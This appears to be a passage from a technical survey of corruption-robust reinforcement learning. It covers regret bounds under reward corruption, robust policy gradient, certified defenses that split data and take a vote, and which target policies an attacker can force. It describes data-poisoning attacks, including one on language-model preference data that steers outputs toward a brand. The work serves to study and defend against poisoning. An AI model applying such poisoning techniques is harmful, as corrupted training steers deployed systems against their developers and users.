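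*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives a regret bound in which the corruption term is added rather than multiplied. It builds on a technique that He and colleagues introduced for linear problems the same year. In the simplest setting, the learner sees information about the current situation, chooses an action and receives a noisy reward. The attacker can alter the reward after seeing the action, and C is the sum of the absolute changes.

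A common approach is to fit a reward function to past data, keep every function that fits nearly as well, and act on the most favorable one. Corruption can push the true function out of this set. Making the set large enough to prevent this brings back a regret of order C · √T. Ye and colleagues instead reduce the weight of data that an attacker could exploit most:

1. Fit a reward function to the past rounds by least squares, dividing each round's squared error by a number σ² for that round.
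2. Keep every reward function that fits almost as well.
3. Take the action that looks best under the most favorable function in this set.
4. Measure how much the functions disagree about the chosen action, relative to how much they disagree about past data. This is the round's uncertainty.
5. Set the round's σ² to its uncertainty divided by α, or to 1 if that is larger. The constant α is inversely proportional to C.

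An uncertain action is thus more attractive to try, but its reward counts for less in the next fit.

For example, suppose there is only one action, C is 10, and the attacker lowers each of the first ten rewards by 1. Let α be 0.1, and let the fit start with one imaginary observation of zero to keep the early estimates stable. If n is the total weight so far, the uncertainty is 1/√n, and each new observation gets a weight of α√n, up to a maximum of 1.

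| After ten observations | Equal weights | Uncertainty weights |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 11 | 2.2 |
| Error caused by the attack | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Uncertainty | 0.30 | 0.67 |

With equal weights, the error is three times the uncertainty, so the learner could confidently reject a good action. Uncertainty weights hold the error within the uncertainty, so the learner keeps trying the action.

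This holds however the attacker spreads its changes. No observation so far has a weight above α√n, so the changes shift the weighted total by at most α√n · C. Dividing by n gives an error of at most αC/√n, which is αC times the uncertainty. Here αC is 1, so the error is at most the uncertainty itself. The weighting slows learning, so reaching an uncertainty of 0.1 takes about 180 clean observations instead of 99.

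If the reward is a linear function of d features, the regret is on the order of

d√T + d · C,

apart from logarithmic factors. Ye and colleagues cite lower bounds showing that no algorithm can do substantially better. For tasks with several steps, they fit the last step first and work backward, adding the estimated value of the next state to each reward. The corruption term is still separate from √T.

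The learner needs a value for C to set α. If it guesses too high, the bound holds with the guess in place of C. If it guesses too low, the regret can grow in proportion to T. The worst-case defense has a similar problem with its assumed margin, but overestimating C does less harm than overestimating the margin. A guess of √T for C keeps the regret on the order of √T when nobody attacks, whereas a large assumed margin can make the worst-case defense give up a great deal of genuine reward.

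### The best bounds so far

According to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), earlier work achieved regret of order √K + C over K episodes in decision processes with finitely many states, and proved a matching lower bound. C includes corruption of both rewards and transitions.

*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a regret bound of roughly U + √(U · C), where U grows only with the square of log T and is smaller when the best actions are clearly better than the others. If U were 100 and C were 10,000, the bound would be 1,100, far less than C. This line of work usually measures regret by the rewards after corruption, so the bound doesn't contradict the lower bounds. The worst-case defense uses the true rewards, and by that measure the learner could lose a further amount on the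 order of C.

The newest result is for single-step problems in which even the true rewards can change adversarially from round to round. Algorithms for such problems, including the Exp3 method that Nika and colleagues use, divide each observed reward by the probability of choosing that action. An attacker can therefore wait until the learner chooses an action that had probability 1/100 and make a change of 1 count as 100. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) proposes an algorithm whose regret, even against this attacker, is on the order of √(dT log K) + dC for K actions. The first term matches the best known rate without corruption, and the second matches the lower bound, again apart from logarithmic factors. The algorithm requires the learner to know C.

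Together, these results leave little room for improvement in the settings they cover. An attacker with a budget of C can always cause a loss on the order of C, so a better algorithm can't help much when C is large.

### When the attacker corrupts a fixed share of the data

If the attacker corrupts 1% of all episodes, C grows with the number of episodes, and so does regret. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ask in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* how good a policy the learner can still find. Their attacker can change the reward and the next state in a share ε of the episodes, and sees every action and outcome before deciding whether to do so.

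They prove that for every algorithm, there is a problem where it has at least a one in four chance of ending up with a policy whose discounted total reward is below the best by ε/(2(1 − γ)) or more, which is ε/2 on the scale of the score. The proof uses two decision processes with no good policy in common. The attacker can make one look like the other by corrupting a few episodes, so more data doesn't help.

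Zhang and colleagues also show that natural policy gradient, an established method that improves a policy in small steps, is fairly robust by itself if altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1, with a loss on the order of √ε. For altered rewards of any size, they add a filter that removes outliers, which gives a loss on the order of ε^(1/4). For an ε of 0.01, these are 0.1 and 0.32 before multiplying by constants that depend on the problem, both far above the lower bound. Both results also assume that the learner can start from a good variety of states.

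The experiments are more encouraging, though they cover only one way of attacking. On six simulated robot tasks, the attacker reversed the rewards in 1% of episodes and multiplied them by up to 64. A widely used algorithm, TRPO, failed completely, and in one demonstration with a larger multiplier, a robot trained with it learned to run backward. With the filter added, TRPO did about as well as it did without an attack. On the hardest task, TRPO coped with multipliers of up to 4 even without the filter, and the filter caught more of the corrupted data as the multiplier grew.

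A learner with a fixed data set can use similar methods but can't gather new data to correct a mistake. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) adapts uncertainty weighting to this case. Recorded data have no natural order for weighting, so the algorithm starts with equal weights and recomputes them until they stop changing much. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) applies the fixed-share assumption to several agents that learn from people's comparisons. Its method also needs data that include enough good behavior to learn from.

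### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The bounds so far contain unknown constants, so a defender can't use them to calculate how many altered records a particular policy can withstand. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes such a number. Its learner has a data set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to one of, say, 50 groups based only on that trajectory's content. The learner trains a separate policy on each group, and the 50 policies vote on the action in every state.

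Adding or removing one trajectory affects one group and therefore at most one vote. K such changes can move K votes from the leading action to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 2K votes is safe. If the vote is 35 to 10, for example, the lead is 25 and the action can withstand 12 changes. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, since the old one leaves one group and the new one may enter another. The certificate therefore covers six replaced trajectories, whatever they contain.

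This certifies that the attack did not change the action, which may still be a bad one. Wu and colleagues also compute a lower bound on the total reward by following every path that K changes could cause. The search works only if the environment is deterministic, and it grows quickly with the number of steps.

Adding up the votes from several recent steps can make the lead harder to overturn. This helped in Freeway, an Atari game where the right action rarely changes from one moment to the next, but often did not in the other two environments.

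*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaces the groups with differential privacy. Its method trains 50 policies, adding different noise to each during training, and combines them by vote. The table compares the methods at similar rewards, using the same basic learning algorithm.

| Game and method | Average reward without an attack | Average number of changes an action can withstand |
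|---|---|---|
| Freeway, ordinary training | 20.1 | – |
| Freeway, groups and vote | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway, noise and vote | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Breakout, ordinary training | 385.4 | – |
| Breakout, groups and vote | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout, noise and vote | 320.8 | 7.6 |

The Freeway data contain 976 trajectories and the Breakout data 3,648. Noise is clearly better in Freeway but only slightly better in Breakout, and both methods lose about a sixth of the reward. The newer definition counts a replaced trajectory as one change instead of two, so the comparison is approximate.

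The noise also gives a lower bound on expected reward that works in random environments. If J is the expected reward after clean training, then after poisoning it is at least

e^(−p) · (J − bδ),

where b is the highest possible total reward, δ is a small probability, and p measures how much the allowed changes can affect the outcome. If δ is negligible, a p of 0.69 guarantees half the reward.

In Freeway, this guarantee holds with up to 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, or about 70 of 976. The paper gives 0.008% for the older method, but that would be less than a tenth of one trajectory here, so the figure must come from different data or count something other than whole trajectories. The older method also required cutting Freeway episodes from 2,000 steps to 400. The improvement is real, but the ratio of the two percentages probably exaggerates it.

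Unlike the worst-case defense, both reward bounds require the defender to measure the trained policies in a clean environment with true rewards.

Voting also works for language models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) divides human preference data into 20 groups and lets the resulting models vote on each token. In one test, an attacker altered 10% of the data to make a model bring up Starbucks. The attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single model and 1.6% against the vote. Altering that much data could affect every group, so no certificate covers this result, but it suggests that voting can help against well more corruption than it is guaranteed to tolerate.

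The certificates are conservative partly because they assume one altered record can change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets tighter limits for classifiers by using information about the models.

### A small attack or an efficient one

Corruption-robust learning assumes a limit on how much the attacker changes, while the worst-case defense assumes that the attacker changes no more than necessary. An attack can satisfy either assumption without satisfying the other.

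In the three-action example, the true rewards for A, B and C are 10, 3 and 9. Suppose the attacker shows the learner 7, 8 and 7 in every round. A learner that settles on B sees a reward 5 too high each time, so the total corruption reaches about 50,000 after 10,000 rounds. With three actions, and leaving out constants, the corruption term in the bound is 150,000. The learner can't lose more than 70,000 in that time, so the bound is useless. The corrupted rewards also look like those of an ordinary problem in which B is best, so the learner sees no inconsistency that would make it distrust them. The worst-case defense still guarantees 7⅓ per round.

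Suppose the learner has 1,000 recorded rewards for each action, and the attacker changes 80 of B's from 3 to 103. B's average rises to 11, while A and C stay at 10 and 9. The worst-case defense handles this attack badly because the attack is wasteful. It treats only A as tied, plays A and B equally often, and predicts an average reward of 10.5 but earns 6.5. A learner that compares medians instead of averages isn't affected, because fewer than half of B's records are wrong.

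| Attack | Learner that tolerates limited corruption | Worst-case defense |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-minimal, in every round | Plays B and earns 3 | Guarantees 7⅓ and earns it |
| Arbitrary, on 80 of 3,000 records | Plays A and earns 10 | Expects 10.5 and earns 6.5 |

In this example, the defender could combine the two by applying the worst-case defense to the medians. If it assumed a margin of at least 1, it would earn 7⅓ after the cost-minimal attack and 9.5 after the arbitrary one. With noisy rewards, the medians would be inexact, so the defender would again have to decide which near-ties to count.

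Constant corruption is less of a problem if each change is tiny. If the attacker can shift each reward by at most 0.01, the loss per round is on the order of d × 0.01, which may be acceptable even though C grows forever. The attack in the example, though, changes rewards by 2 to 5 units when the best action is only 7 units better than the worst.

### Targets that a limited attacker cannot force

As the work of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues shows, a limited attacker can't force some targets even on an undefended learner. Their test is for linear Markov decision processes, in which transitions as well as rewards depend linearly on known features. It looks for altered rewards that maximize a lead, ε, under three conditions:

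- In every state the target policy visits, the target's action has a Q-value at least ε above that of any other action.
- The rewards for the target's own actions stay the same.
- The altered rewards stay within a fixed bound.

The attacker can force the target policy with total tampering that grows more slowly than the number of episodes if and only if the largest possible ε is positive. The second condition keeps total tampering low because the attacker changes nothing while the learner follows the target.

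In the three-action example, suppose the attacker can change any one reward by at most Δ, a version of the bound the proof also allows. B's reward has to stay at 3, so the attacker must lower A's from 10 to below 3. The largest ε is therefore Δ − 7, and the attacker can force B with little total corruption only if Δ is more than 7.

If the test finds a target vulnerable, an attack with limited tampering can still succeed against any learner that would eventually learn the best policy. The attacker needs to tamper only when the learner departs from the target, which happens about as often as the learner's ordinary regret allows. Over a million episodes, a learner with regret of order √T might therefore take about 1,000 units of tampering, while one built to tolerate more corruption, with regret of order T^(3/4), might take about 32,000. This fits the result of Ye and colleagues, in which tolerating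 more corruption means a higher regret bound. Robustness increases the tampering needed to force the target but can't prevent the attack altogether.

If the test finds a target robust and the attacker's total tampering is limited, a defense against that target may be unnecessary. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove this for LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm with no special protection. The proof does not cover every other algorithm, and the attacker may still be able to force a different harmful policy or slow the learning down. A designer would have to test each policy that would do serious damage.

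In experiments on learned approximations of three control tasks, the attacker produced the target behavior in 7% to 12% of the cases that the test had classed as robust. That is too many to rely on the test alone where a successful attack would be dangerous. The same task could also be classed as robust in one approximation and vulnerable in another, so the result may not apply to the original task.

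The test also needs the true rewards for the target's actions. A designer who has them can run the test before training begins, but a learner that has received only a poisoned reward table cannot. An attacker's edit to such a table counts as corruption only once, however long the learner uses the table, so a limit that depends on the number of episodes does not protect the learner.
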